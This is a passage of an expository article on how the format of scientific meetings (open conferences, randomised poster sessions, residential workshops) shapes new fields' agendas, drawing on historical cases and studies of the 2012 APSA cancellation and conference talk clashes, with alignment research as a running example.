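# How the format of scientific meetings shapes the agendas of new research fields

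## How a meeting can shape what a field studies

Scientists hold meetings to present results, argue about them, find people to work with and plan what to do next. In an established field, university departments, journals, degree courses and funding programmes also influence what people study. A new field has few of these. Its early members may be a few dozen people scattered over several disciplines, and their first meetings can affect which problems they take up. The size of that effect, and how much of it comes from the design of the meeting, are harder to establish than accounts of famous meetings suggest.

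A field's *agenda* is the set of problems that people in the field consider worth working on and funding, in order of priority. A meeting's *convening format* is its set of design choices: who sets the question, which people the organisers invite and how many, how long the meeting lasts, whether it is on the record, who drafts the results, and what output the organisers require.

The conference on software that NATO's Science Committee sponsored at Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968 illustrates most of these choices. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) reports that a study group chose the question and suggested inviting about 50 experts from computer makers, universities, software houses and users. The meeting lasted five days, with separate working groups on the design, production and servicing of software. Reporters took notes and ran a tape recorder. Naur and Randell then wrote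 the report, naming the speakers and leaving the disagreements unresolved.

Other organisers want a *consensus statement*, a single text issued as the shared view of the participants. They then need an *endorsement threshold*, the share of participants who must back the text before it appears in the meeting's name. Some also adopt a *scope rule*, a decision not to discuss certain questions. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, for example, excluded biological weapons.

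Alignment research is a young field where many of these choices are still open. It aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the behaviour that people intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, though people disagree about who belongs to that wider field. Many alignment meetings are selective. The non-profit FAR.AI brought more than 200 people to the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* in March and held the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, which was off the record by default, in July. Its *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* in September was invite-only, though people could apply. The field also has a busy online meeting place, the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018. The forum's guide for newcomers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its members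 do not yet agree on a set of problems and methods. The guide also argues that a well-designed forum now serves such a field better than journals or conferences do.

### Five routes from meeting to agenda

A meeting can affect a field's agenda by bringing collaborators together, spreading ideas, naming and framing a problem, marking who counts as an expert, or influencing where funding goes. One meeting may do several of these.

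Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna did not know each other when they went to a microbiology conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in 2011. The programme had one small session on CRISPR, then an obscure topic in the study of bacteria. According to Chemistry World (2020), they ran into each other in a café and walked around the old town, talking about what a system called CRISPR-Cas9 might be doing in bacteria. Time reported that they realised on those walks that they had complementary skills. In a joint paper in 2012, they turned the system into a tool for cutting DNA precisely, and in 2020 they shared the Nobel prize in chemistry. No organiser planned their encounter, but the conference format brought them to the same town, gave them free time and included a session that interested them both. Their specialty was so small that they might well have met somewhere else a year later. Some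 organisers arrange more of the contact between participants. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) analyses the Scialog conferences, where an algorithm assigns participants to discussion groups.

Ideas can spread faster at a meeting than in print. In June 1947 the US National Academy of Sciences paid for 24 physicists to spend three days at an inn on Shelter Island, New York. Three discussion leaders, including Robert Oppenheimer, had chosen the topics. The main problem was in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons and light interact, where calculations beyond the first approximation gave infinite answers. Willis Lamb reported a new measurement of the energy levels of hydrogen. Hans Bethe soon made a calculation that matched it, as the American Physical Society's *Ram's Head Inn* recounts, and within a year or two other theorists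 had removed the infinities. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Shelter Island Conference* traces significant advances to the discussion of such results, though the Academy sponsored the meeting and has reason to view it favorably. Lamb would surely have published the measurement anyway, but the meeting let him present it early to the few people best able to explain it.

Garmisch is the usual example of a meeting naming a field. Its study group chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative, because it implied that making software needed the kind of theory and practical discipline found in established branches of engineering. Described this way, late and faulty programs seem to result from poor method, which research could improve. *The origin of "software engineering"* (Meyer, 2013) documents use of the phrase more than two years before the conference. *Dijkstra's Crisis*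 (Haigh, 2010) disputes the standard story that a cross-section of the industry discovered a common "software crisis" at Garmisch and endorsed a new discipline to solve it. Haigh argues that talk of crisis became common mainly after a 1972 lecture by Edsger Dijkstra, a Garmisch participant. On these accounts, the conference had the smaller role of popularizing an existing name.

An invitation can indicate a person's standing in a field. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim reports that the London workshop accepted only about 15% of the applicants from Lim's research fellowship, which itself accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants. The Alignment Forum formalizes standing through membership. Its 2021 guide puts the number of members at 50 to 100 and sets the bar for membership above "working on AI Alignment professionally". Members can post without review and promote other people's posts to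 the forum. The people a field recognizes as experts thus help set its agenda by deciding, in part, what everyone else gets to read.

Meetings shape what a field studies most directly by influencing funding. In December 1985 Charles DeLisi, who headed the biological research office of the US Department of Energy, was planning a project to sequence the human genome. The department asked Los Alamos National Laboratory to hold a workshop at Santa Fe the following March to find out whether scientists thought the project feasible. The department's *History of the DOE Human Genome Program* (1992) records that they did, "with virtual unanimity". Participants followed up with letters, which formed the basis of DeLisi's memo proposing the project to the department's leadership, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Charles DeLisi Collection*. Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project* (1991)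 recounts that DeLisi then moved $4.5 million of the existing 1987 budget into genome work. The unanimity is somewhat weaker evidence of scientists' support because the department that wanted the project had also arranged the meeting. Coverage in *Science* was generally negative.

### Created, sped up or recorded

A meeting *created* an agenda if the field would not have taken up the problem without it, *sped up* an agenda if the field would have taken it up later anyway, and only *recorded* one if the decision had already been made. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the meeting, but the dates often help to tell these cases apart. Three meetings on the human genome project fall into different categories.

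The closest example of a meeting creating a field is a workshop at the University of California at Santa Cruz in May 1985. Robert Sinsheimer, the chancellor, wanted a project big enough to win back a large donation that the university had just lost, so he invited leading experts on mapping and sequencing DNA. They agreed that systematic work on both made sense. According to UC Santa Cruz's *The 1985 Santa Cruz Workshop*, the question had become "Should it be done?" Sinsheimer sent a summary to possible funders but heard nothing back, and the university never built an institute for the project. The workshop had more effect through Walter Gilbert, a prominent molecular biologist who was added late to the guest list. He left an enthusiast and promoted the project at other conferences and in the press. Yet DeLisi came to the idea separately, while reading a draft government report on mutations.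 A colleague had heard of the California meeting but did not know what had come of it. There would probably still have been a genome project without Santa Cruz, though perhaps with fewer supporters among molecular biologists.

The Santa Fe workshop helped DeLisi's plan through the bureaucracy, but it cannot have created the agenda, because he already had the idea and a superior's support. It may also have changed the plan's priorities. The memo from Los Alamos before Christmas had been about sequencing and barely mentioned mapping. The participants at Santa Fe called for physical mapping first, and by May the department's plan put sequencing in a second phase.

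The third meeting was a panel of 14 scientists whom the department asked for advice. They first considered budget figures in February 1987, after the department had made its budget agreement with the White House, dated 18 December 1986. When the panel endorsed the project in its report that spring, the decision had already been made. The report's call for the department to lead the national effort did not fully reflect the members' views; in later interviews, Cook-Deegan learned that at least seven of the 14 had reservations about giving the department a free hand.

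### The selection effect

Dates can rule out a meeting as a cause, but they are less useful for showing that it had an effect, because people who attend meetings differ from people who do not. A *selection effect* is a difference that comes from who attends a meeting rather than from the meeting's effect on them.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 200 are keen collaborators who each start four new joint projects a year, and the other 800 each start one. The organisers of a workshop invite 100 people and, sensibly enough, prefer the well connected: 80 keen collaborators and 20 others. Suppose also that the workshop is useless and changes nobody's behaviour. The following year looks like this:

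| | Keen collaborators | Others | New projects | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited (100) | 80 | 20 | 340 | 3.4 |
| Not invited (900) | 120 | 780 | 1,260 | 1.4 |

The invited researchers each started more than twice as many projects as the others, and an organiser could truthfully report this to funders. Comparing people with their own past would show that the meeting did not cause the gap, since the same gap existed the year before. That check fails when organisers are good at spotting people who are about to become more productive anyway. A firmer answer needs a *natural experiment*, in which an accident or rule determines which of a group of similar people attend, so that researchers can compare their later work. The late cancellation of a large political science meeting in 2012 was one such experiment.

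Selection on this scale happens in practice. Haigh found that 28 of the 53 full participants at Garmisch had already contributed directly to Algol, an international programming language project running since 1958. So if the pioneers of software engineering worked closely together after the meeting, many of them were continuing a collaboration that was already years old.

### Three ideas from sociology

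Sociologists call a network like the one around Algol an *invisible college*. Diana Crane's 1972 book *Invisible Colleges* defines the term as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area", according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*. Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. Early researchers asked whether scientists in a specialty formed social groups or simply read each other's papers, as Crane (1989) recalled in *How Scientists Communicate*. The studies found groups, though Crane described the model built on them as rather speculative and the data as very limited. This line of research grew out of a small meeting that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price held in an office at Yale. Critics object that the idea doesn't explain how invisible colleges form. Meetings may create them, but an invitation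 list may equally well reflect a college that already existed.

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, give a more political account. They define a movement as an organised, collective effort to push through a programme of intellectual change that goes against what a field expects of its members. They propose that such a movement is more likely to arise when high-status people are unhappy with the field's direction. They also propose that it is more likely to succeed when it can get money, jobs and prestige, when it has places where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits, and when it frames its ideas to fit the concerns of the people it wants to persuade. A meeting's format can help provide both the contact and the framing. If the contact needs to be sustained, a series of workshops or a permanent forum should help a movement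 more than a single weekend.

Alignment researchers noticed this theory early. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations in the field. Frickel said the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken, and that ideas win when their champions organise support. However, the four propositions were a starting point drawn from case studies, which Frickel conceded cannot by themselves support general conclusions.

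Meetings themselves are the subject of the third idea. Lampel and Meyer (2008), in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, define *field-configuring events* as temporary social organisations, such as conferences, trade shows and award ceremonies, that "encapsulate and shape" the development of a field. They list six traits. Such an event

- brings people from different professions, organisations and regions to one place;
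- lasts from a few hours to a few days;
- leaves unstructured time for meeting face to face;
- includes ceremony;
- lets participants exchange information and make sense of it together;
- produces contacts and reputations that people can use elsewhere.

Lampel and Meyer call these events both products and drivers of a field, so a meeting can record an agenda or change one. They also distinguish events with a strong mandate, whose decisions the field accepts as authoritative, from events with a weak mandate, which influence the field indirectly through the conversations and projects that small groups of participants start. Organisers often fail to get the result they planned, and events that were not meant to redirect a field sometimes do. In the history of the genome project, for example, the Department of Energy sponsored a meeting in Alta, Utah, in December 1984 on whether new DNA methods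 could detect mutations in survivors of the atomic bombs. The participants concluded that the methods could not yet do so, but their discussion went into the draft report that later gave DeLisi the idea of sequencing the genome.

### Agreeing too early and closing the field

The same routes can harm a field through *premature convergence*, in which it settles on one approach before anyone has tested the alternatives enough to reject them. Requiring participants to agree on a text by the last afternoon clearly encourages this, but habits of communication may matter as much as deadlines. David, in *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'*, models research communities as networks in which statements circulate and gain validity as reliable knowledge. In this model, the norms for passing statements on affect what the group accepts.

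*Insularity* is a field's tendency to read, cite, hire and invite mainly its own members. It often harms a field by leading it to omit something that outsiders would have caught. The Department of Energy's early genome plans contained very little on genetic linkage mapping, which locates genes by tracing how families inherit them. Cook-Deegan considers such mapping arguably the most important first step for making the project useful to researchers. Biologists outside the department noticed the omission, and it divided them from the project's planners.

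The two dangers often occur together, because a group that invites only its own members hears fewer objections, but either can occur alone. The committee in charge of Algol, for example, was a close circle, and many of its members had worked together for years. In December 1968 it approved a new version of the language, and seven members signed a minority report calling the result obsolete.

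## Large open conferences: a cancelled meeting and clashing schedules

The annual meeting of the American Political Science Association (APSA) is a large open conference. Authors from more than 700 institutions bring close to 3,000 papers, which the organisers sort into 52 main themes and spread over four days. The 2012 meeting was due to start in New Orleans on 30 August, but the association cancelled it at less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The full programme was already public, so economists had a list of some 4,200 people who had planned to attend the cancelled meeting.

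The list removes most of the selection effect, because the people on it had applied and the organisers had accepted them, as in any other year. The experiment is imperfect because 1,109 academics had earlier signed a petition for a boycott over Louisiana's refusal to recognise same-sex marriages. About half of them had been on the programme of a large political science conference in those years, but only 30 of that half registered for New Orleans. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) found no sign that the boycotters had gone to a rival conference instead or that they differed from the average participant.

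### Comparing two changes

Comparing the 2012 group with earlier APSA participants would not be enough, because political scientists in general might have written fewer joint papers after 2012 for reasons unrelated to the cancellation. The *difference-in-differences* method accounts for this by measuring the same change in a second group, unaffected by the cancellation, and subtracting it from the change among APSA participants.

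The second group here came from the Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA), whose annual meeting is the other large conference in the field and has almost the same format. It takes place in April, so the storm could not have affected who attended in 2012. With invented figures for the share of participants who later write a paper with someone else at the same conference, the calculation looks like this:

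| | Earlier years | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled conference | 18% | 14% | −4 points |
| Comparison conference | 15% | 13% | −2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2 points |

The share at the cancelled conference fell by four points. It would probably have fallen by two points anyway, since the share at the comparison conference fell by two without a hurricane. The remaining two points are the estimated effect of the cancellation. The two conferences can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes that their shares would have changed by the same amount if the storm had missed New Orleans. Nobody can observe that, so the best available check is whether the participants changed, for instance in how much they had published or how many co-authors they had. For most such traits, Campos and colleagues found no significant shift between the two conferences in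 2012.

### The collaborations that went missing

The data cover 17,467 academics listed on the programmes of the two conferences from 2009 to 2012, and about 86 million possible pairs of them. A pair counted as collaborating if they posted a joint working paper between one and three years after the conference, or published a joint article in a somewhat later period. Pairs already presenting a paper together did not count.

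About 15.6% of participants went on to write with another participant from the same conference. The cancellation lowered that likelihood by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 16%. This estimate comes from a regression that also compares people with themselves in other years. The simple averages show a smaller fall of 1.6 points. The raw loss was 76 collaborations, out of more than 8.8 million pairs who could have met in New Orleans.

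Collaborations between people at different institutions fell by 17–25%, depending on the sample, but Campos and colleagues detected no clear change among people at the same institution, who could talk at work. The sharpest fall was among people presenting in the same theme. The estimate implies that holding the conference roughly doubles people's chance of finding a co-author within their theme. Sharing a session made no detectable difference, which would be surprising if the talks themselves brought people together. The result for themes is less secure than the overall one, because it shrinks by half and loses statistical significance when the sample includes only chairs, discussants and sole authors, the people most certain to have attended.

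Missing the conference did not measurably reduce the number of papers people published. Some of them seem to have found other co-authors, though the evidence for this is weak. The joint papers that did appear were in slightly worse journals, about five places lower in a ranking of 149. Conferences may help people find better partners, or they may give existing partners a chance to improve a paper face to face. To separate these explanations, Campos and colleagues looked at papers due to be presented in New Orleans. If meeting face to face mattered, the cancellation should have harmed papers with two authors on the programme in their own right more than papers with only one. They found no such difference and favour the first explanation, though their test of journal quality used only 206 published papers.

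Another way to check this is to look at the *co-authorship network*, which links researchers who have written a paper together. Its *clustering coefficient* measures how much people work in cliques. For example, a researcher's four co-authors form six possible pairs. If three of those pairs have also written together, the researcher's coefficient is 0.5, and if all six have, it is 1. Clustering fell among every group of participants in the years after their conference, but among APSA participants it fell least for the 2012 group, by 0.030 compared with 0.039 to 0.047 for the three earlier groups. Campos and colleagues conclude that conferences lead researchers to work less in cliques.

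The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The falls at APSA had been getting smaller every year before the storm, and those at the MPSA meeting, which went ahead, varied by about as much. With statistical controls, the effect is significant only after excluding people who attended both conferences in the same year. Their later co-authors count towards both sides of the comparison, which is a reason to exclude them, but the result is clearly less firm than the finding that collaboration fell.

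The finding about themes may be more useful for understanding a field's agenda. The conference introduced people from different universities who were already working on similar things. This should make collaboration within a field less insular, but it gives much less reason to expect anyone to take up a different problem.

### Papers that nobody heard presented

De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same storm to study how conferences affect the papers presented there. They followed 29,142 papers scheduled for the APSA and MPSA meetings between 2009 and 2012, again using the difference between the two changes. They estimate that presentation at the conference brought a paper four to seven extra downloads from the Social Science Research Network, a site for working papers. That is large relative to the average of about nine downloads,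 which was low because most of the papers never appeared on the site.

Citations followed the same pattern. The cancellation lowered a paper's chance of being cited at least once by about three percentage points after two years and by five to six points after four. Only 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited after four years, so a conference seems to raise the chance by roughly 40%. The effect is mostly on whether a paper is cited at all, since after four years there was no significant effect on the chance of reaching five or more citations. The estimated effect on being cited at all loses significance when the analysis keeps only papers that closely resemble each other across the two conferences, though its size barely changes.

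These figures may well understate the effect of a conference. The authors had already written their papers and prepared their talks before the cancellation, and the association posted the printed programme to all participants, so they could still find out who was working on what. They missed only the talks and the conversations afterwards.

A talk could raise citations in two ways. It may *advertise* the paper to people in the room, or it may help the paper to *mature*, because the author gets comments and encouragement and goes on to finish it. Advertising should produce extra citations mainly from other participants, whereas a better paper should attract them from everywhere. De Leon and McQuillin found signs of both, for different authors:

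- Less established authors gained most. They were people outside the top ten institutions, often with no earlier publications or no citations. Their extra citations did not come especially from people at the conference, which suggests that their papers had improved.
- Authors with a stronger record showed no clear overall gain, but they did get more citations from people in their own session. For them the talk seems to have worked as an advertisement.

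Papers also seemed to lose most from the cancellation when a highly cited academic was due to chair or comment on the session and another was due to present in it. The differences between types of session were mostly not significant, so this is only a hint that good feedback matters. It is relevant to the format of meetings because organisers choose the chairs and discussants. Many people in a new field have no track record and few obvious places to get comments, so a conference might help a new field more than it helps political science, though neither study tested this. The two studies also don't independently confirm each other, because both depend on one hurricane and the same comparison conference.

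### Talks that clash

A cancellation removes the talks, dinners and corridor conversations all at once. To isolate the effect of the talks, Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, used the fact that interesting talks at large conferences are often scheduled at the same time.

The data come from Confer, an app that let people browse a conference's papers, mark the ones they liked and receive a personal timetable. It ran at 25 computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020. The analysis covers 2,481 users, 5,996 papers and 83,726 marks. All the papers were final versions, so comments from the audience could no longer improve them, and anyone who missed a talk could easily read the paper online.

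Suppose that two users both mark a paper on the same topic. One has nothing else at that time. The other has marked two more talks in the same slot and can see only one of the three. On average, then, the second user has a third of the first user's opportunity to see the talk. If seeing talks matters, people with fewer clashes should cite the paper more often. The model is

*chance of citing = τ ÷ (number of clashes + 1) + paper effect + user effect*

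where τ is the effect of having a full opportunity to see the talk. The paper effect absorbs whatever makes a paper popular with everyone, including a good time slot or a famous author. The user effect absorbs a person's general habits, such as marking everything or citing widely. What remains is whether a particular user happened to have a clash with a particular paper.

Within two years, users with no chance of seeing a talk would have cited about 2.4% of the papers they had marked. A full opportunity to see the talk added 1.5 percentage points, an increase of 62.5%. Teplitskiy and colleagues call this intentional diffusion because the user had planned to learn about the paper. After five years, the gap was 2.4 points, on a base of 3.7%.

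People also sit through talks they did not come for, since it is awkward to walk out between speakers. Diffusion is *unplanned*, or serendipitous, when someone cites a paper they had not marked that was presented in the same session as one they had. A timetable without clashes raised the chance of this from 0.4% to 0.9%. To compare planned and unplanned diffusion, Teplitskiy and colleagues assigned each pair of user and paper an estimated effect, reduced it to account for clashes, and added up the results. The talks accounted for about 935 planned cases of a user citing a paper and 410 unplanned ones, so 30.5% of the diffusion they caused was unplanned.

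That share is a rough calculation. It misses papers that people came across over coffee or by wandering into the wrong room, so the true share of unplanned diffusion at a conference could be higher. It could also be lower, because some users may have known about a paper and not marked it. The total is modest, at around 1,345 cases among some 192,000 pairings.

People who badly want to see a talk may delete everything else in that slot, in which case the papers without clashes would be the ones they were going to cite anyway. To check this, Teplitskiy and colleagues reran the analysis using only papers with a clash. If such deletions had produced the result, the effect should have shrunk, but it rose to 4.3 points for marked papers and 1.8 for unmarked ones. They suggest that younger researchers, who mark more papers and so have more clashes, may also learn more from talks. Controlling for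 how close the paper was to the user's own work, and for whether user and author shared an institution, did not change the results. The data record only whether people had the opportunity to attend, and many with a free slot surely didn't go, so the effect of hearing a talk is probably larger.

The ideas that spread this way were mostly close to the user's earlier work. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured the distance between each paper and that work using a language model's representation of titles and abstracts. In the closest quarter, the opportunity to see a talk added 2.7 points for marked papers and 1.9 for unmarked ones. In the two most distant quarters, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. People may skip distant talks, or they may hear them and find nothing they can use. A further comparison, which allows for how distant the marked papers in a session were, points towards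 the second explanation. This is discouraging for organisers who hope that putting two disciplines on one programme will get each to use the other's ideas.

Together with the result on themes from New Orleans, this suggests that the main effect of large conferences is that 15-minute talks help researchers notice useful work they would otherwise miss, even in their own area. Organisers have some influence over what gets noticed, because they decide which papers share a session and which compete for the same slot. A paper on an unfashionable problem may gain more readers if it is presented alongside a popular talk than if it has a session of its own.

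### Scientists shut out of meetings

These studies concern a single missed conference or talk, but after the First World War a large part of the scientific world missed conferences for years. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied what happened when scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in the Central Powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary.

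Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918. When congresses resumed, Allied scientists organised a boycott to punish their German and Austrian colleagues for supporting the war. It kept Germans out of every international conference in 1919, about 85% in 1920 and about half in 1925. Germany had sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912. It sent none in 1920 or 1924, and 106 in 1928, after the boycott had ended.

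Journals also stopped arriving on time. Iaria and colleagues measured the delays using the date stamps that Harvard librarians put on each issue. A leading German journal of analytical chemistry took 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 in 1917. The delay was still close to 150 days in 1919 and 100 in the early 1920s.

Before the war, roughly a quarter of the recent research that scientists cited came from the other camp. After 1914, that share fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from home. Scientists more likely did not know about the newer work than avoided it out of resentment, because they kept citing their enemies' pre-war papers.

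Iaria and colleagues also compared the titles of papers, using a technique that treats words as related if they tend to occur in the same contexts, such as "manifolds" and "topology". After 1914, the similarity between papers from opposing camps fell by almost half a standard deviation relative to the similarity between papers from the same country. There was no such change for neutral countries, and leaving out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, made little difference. This is the closest any of the four studies comes to measuring an agenda, and it indicates that scientists who stopped hearing from each other began to work on different things.

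Output also suffered. Before the war, American biochemists had relied heavily on leading German research, while American biologists had relied mostly on American research. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. The effect was strongest for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of foreign research, ranked by later citations.

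Only the timing helps to separate the effect of the missing conferences from that of the late journals. The war disrupted both. From 1919 the journals came faster, but the boycott still kept Germans away from most meetings. If only the journals mattered, the camps should have begun to converge as soon as deliveries improved. Instead, the average gap was slightly wider during the boycott than during the war, both in citations (0.25 against 0.22) and in the similarity of titles (0.53 standard deviations against 0.46). This favours the missing conferences as the explanation, and so does the size of the remaining delay, since a journal arriving three months late hardly explains why scientists ignored work up to five years old.

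The case is still weak. The differences between the two periods are well within the margin of error. Citations also lag, since a paper from 1919 drew on research published from 1915 onwards, much of which had arrived very late. In the yearly figures, citations start to recover after 1919, when journals were improving and the ban was still almost complete. The boycott also cut Germans off from Allied scientific associations, so even its separate effect would not come from meetings alone. The study shows that isolation changes what scientists work on, but not how much of the isolation came from closed conferences.

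### What counting papers leaves out

Three of the four studies do not measure a field's agenda. A paper can gain a citation without leading anyone to change topic, and two people who meet at a conference can write an article that each would have written with somebody else. A talk that convinced 20 people to drop a line of work might produce no citations. To detect a change of agenda, researchers would have to compare what people worked on before and after a meeting, both for participants and for similar people who did not attend. The New Orleans data include the title of every paper and would allow a similar comparison, but neither study used them that way.

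The fields were also old enough to have an agenda already. APSA's organisers could sort papers into 52 themes because political scientists broadly agree on the parts of their subject. A field with no settled list of problems has no such themes, and people at its first conference may have to invent them. It also has no other conference to use as a comparison. The collaboration rates at large conferences don't carry over to smaller meetings either. At the 2009 APSA meeting, about six in every 100,000 possible pairs later wrote together. A workshop of 50 people has 1,225 possible pairs, so at that rate it would produce a collaboration about once in every 14 meetings. Small workshops presumably do far better, because their participants have more in common and more time to talk, but studies of large conferences don't measure how much better. Experiments that assign people to particular conversations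 give better evidence on that.

Three of the studies also compare having access to a meeting with not having it, so they are of little help in deciding how to design one. Only the work on clashing talks examines the effect of part of the format. It covers past conferences where anyone could read the papers online and a finished paper was decent evidence that its authors understood their subject.

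That last condition has weakened. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but the committee limits each author to five submissions, makes the submissions public with the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

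With the video, part of the talk comes before the committee chooses papers and serves as a test of understanding. Because submissions are public, people can read a paper and judge its authors by it even if the committee rejects it. The limit affects the agenda most directly, since very productive authors must now decide which five of their results deserve the field's attention. Even with the limit, the conference's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, while the two previous editions drew about 800.

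## Small meetings that assign people to talk to one another

Organisers of a small meeting can decide who attends and who spends time together. If they assign rooms by lottery, they also create an experiment in which researchers can compare pairs of scientists who shared a room with pairs who did not. Self-selection into rooms does not bias the comparison because nobody chose their room.

### Twelve rooms at Harvard

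*Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at an evening symposium for prospective grant applicants. In late 2011 a grants programme at Harvard Medical School offered up to 15 grants of $50,000 for applying advanced imaging, such as magnetic resonance and PET scans, to unmet medical needs. The organisers wanted imaging specialists, who know the tools, to meet clinicians, who know the diseases. Anyone who hoped to apply had to send in a short statement of interest and attend the symposium.

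*Engineering Serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2019) describes a meeting that about 400 people attended over three nights in early 2012. Each night opened with a half-hour introduction for everyone. People then went to one of four rooms, assigned at random beforehand, for two 45-minute poster sessions. Every poster covered the same three questions: what the scientist was asking, why it mattered, and what the research needed to succeed. Half the people in a room stood by their posters while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet of all the posters with contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information about each other as people who had shared a room, and missed only the conversation.

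Of the 6,730 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28%) applied for a grant together, compared with 33 (0.16%) of the 20,059 pairs who came on the same night but sat in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues put the increase at almost 70%, but that is only roughly eight extra pairs, since about 11 of the 19 would have applied together anyway. The difference is significant only at the 10% level in the simple comparison, though it reaches the 5% level with some controls. Neither coming on the same night nor having neighbouring posters made a detectable difference.

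Readers can also work out which pairs these were from the percentages in the paper. A scientist's clinical area here is the one given in their statement of interest, such as neurology or oncology.

| Pairs who applied together | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 830 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,390 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,900 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,670 (0.14%) |

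The whole increase from sharing a room came from people who already worked on the same kind of disease. The organisers particularly wanted to bring imaging specialists and clinicians together, but pairs with one of each gained no more from a shared room than pairs of clinicians did. These results fit the evidence from New Orleans, where cancelling the conference did the most harm to collaboration within a theme.

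Boudreau and colleagues also report that sharing a room had a larger effect on pairs that had co-authored before and on pairs that included a woman. The first finding is based on two pairs, and the second is not clearly significant.

### The same scientists six years later

Applying for a grant together is an early form of collaboration that takes fairly little effort. The published version of *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. It also tracked who had talked to whom, using electronic badges that everyone wore and that registered when they faced another badge within a metre. About a quarter of the badges failed. The 306 scientists whose badges worked formed 15,817 pairs who attended on the same night, and the badges recorded at least a minute of conversation for 7.8% of these pairs.

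People assigned to a room still choose whom to talk to, so comparing pairs who talked with pairs who did not would bring back the selection effect. Lane and colleagues avoided this by using the room lottery as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the chance of a conversation. Their figures imply that sharing a room raised the chance of a recorded conversation by about 13 percentage points. If sharing a room also raised a pair's later output by 0.013 papers, the estimated effect of each conversation would be 0.1 papers. This calculation multiplies both the effect of sharing a room and its uncertainty by about eight. It also assumes that people learned nothing from a poster unless they talked to its owner.

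On average, the meeting had no detectable effect on how many papers a pair wrote together, how often they cited each other or how many topics they took up from each other. Lane and colleagues found the effects they emphasise only when they divided the pairs by how similar the two scientists were.

Their headline result is that a conversation led to 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose fields partly overlapped. These pairs were only 1.9% of the total, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more. A pair could count as partly overlapping only if at least one of the two people had named two clinical areas. About 4% of the statements did so, which means the result depends on perhaps a dozen people. The 2019 version of the paper sorted pairs only into same field and different field, and found no gain in joint papers for either group.

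After talking, pairs from the same field wrote an estimated 0.98 fewer joint papers and cited each other about three fewer times. The effects can't be that large, because the second would mean that these pairs cited each other about minus two times. In the more believable direct comparison between rooms, same-field pairs who shared a room cited each other about 0.4 fewer times over the six years. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists who discover they are rivals avoid giving each other credit. The scientists may also have moved to different problems to avoid duplicating each other's work, which would be a real change in what they studied. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

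Similar interests had a different effect from similar fields. Lane and colleagues measured interests by the subject keywords that medical librarians attach to papers, and looked for keywords that one scientist had used before the symposium and the other used only afterwards. For pairs who already shared 3 to 11 keywords, a conversation raised the share of such borrowed keywords in their later work from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as one paper has. Pairs with very few or very many keywords in common showed no clear gain. This is decent evidence that a short conversation can pass on a topic if the listener already knows something about it.

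### A week at a Gordon Research Conference

Many small meetings give researchers more contact than a 90-minute session with strangers from the same university. The Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series in the natural sciences, bring 80 to 150 specialists to a remote site for a week. People apply with an abstract, everyone attends the same talks, and the organisers keep the afternoons free for informal activities. Participants may not record the talks or cite them without permission, which encourages people to present unpublished work.

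Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied 15 of these conferences on biological topics, held between 1992 and 1995. They had planned to compare attendees with people who were accepted but did not attend. The series' managers would not release that information for privacy reasons, so Chai and Freeman instead matched the 1,254 attendees with about 2,000 biologists who had similar research topics, experience and publication records.

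The first method is difference-in-differences, as in the New Orleans study, with the matched biologists as the comparison group. It can't correct for people who attended because they were already looking for a collaborator. The second method therefore replaces actual attendance with attendance predicted from three instruments: how far away a person lived, how long they had been publishing, and how closely they resembled the average attendee. For example, a biologist 50 miles from a conference in New Hampshire is more likely to go than an equally ambitious one in California. If distance is otherwise unrelated to whom they later write papers with, it can stand in for random assignment.

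| Rise in collaboration with other attendees | Actual attendance | Predicted attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Had already written with another attendee | about 38% | 19.5% |
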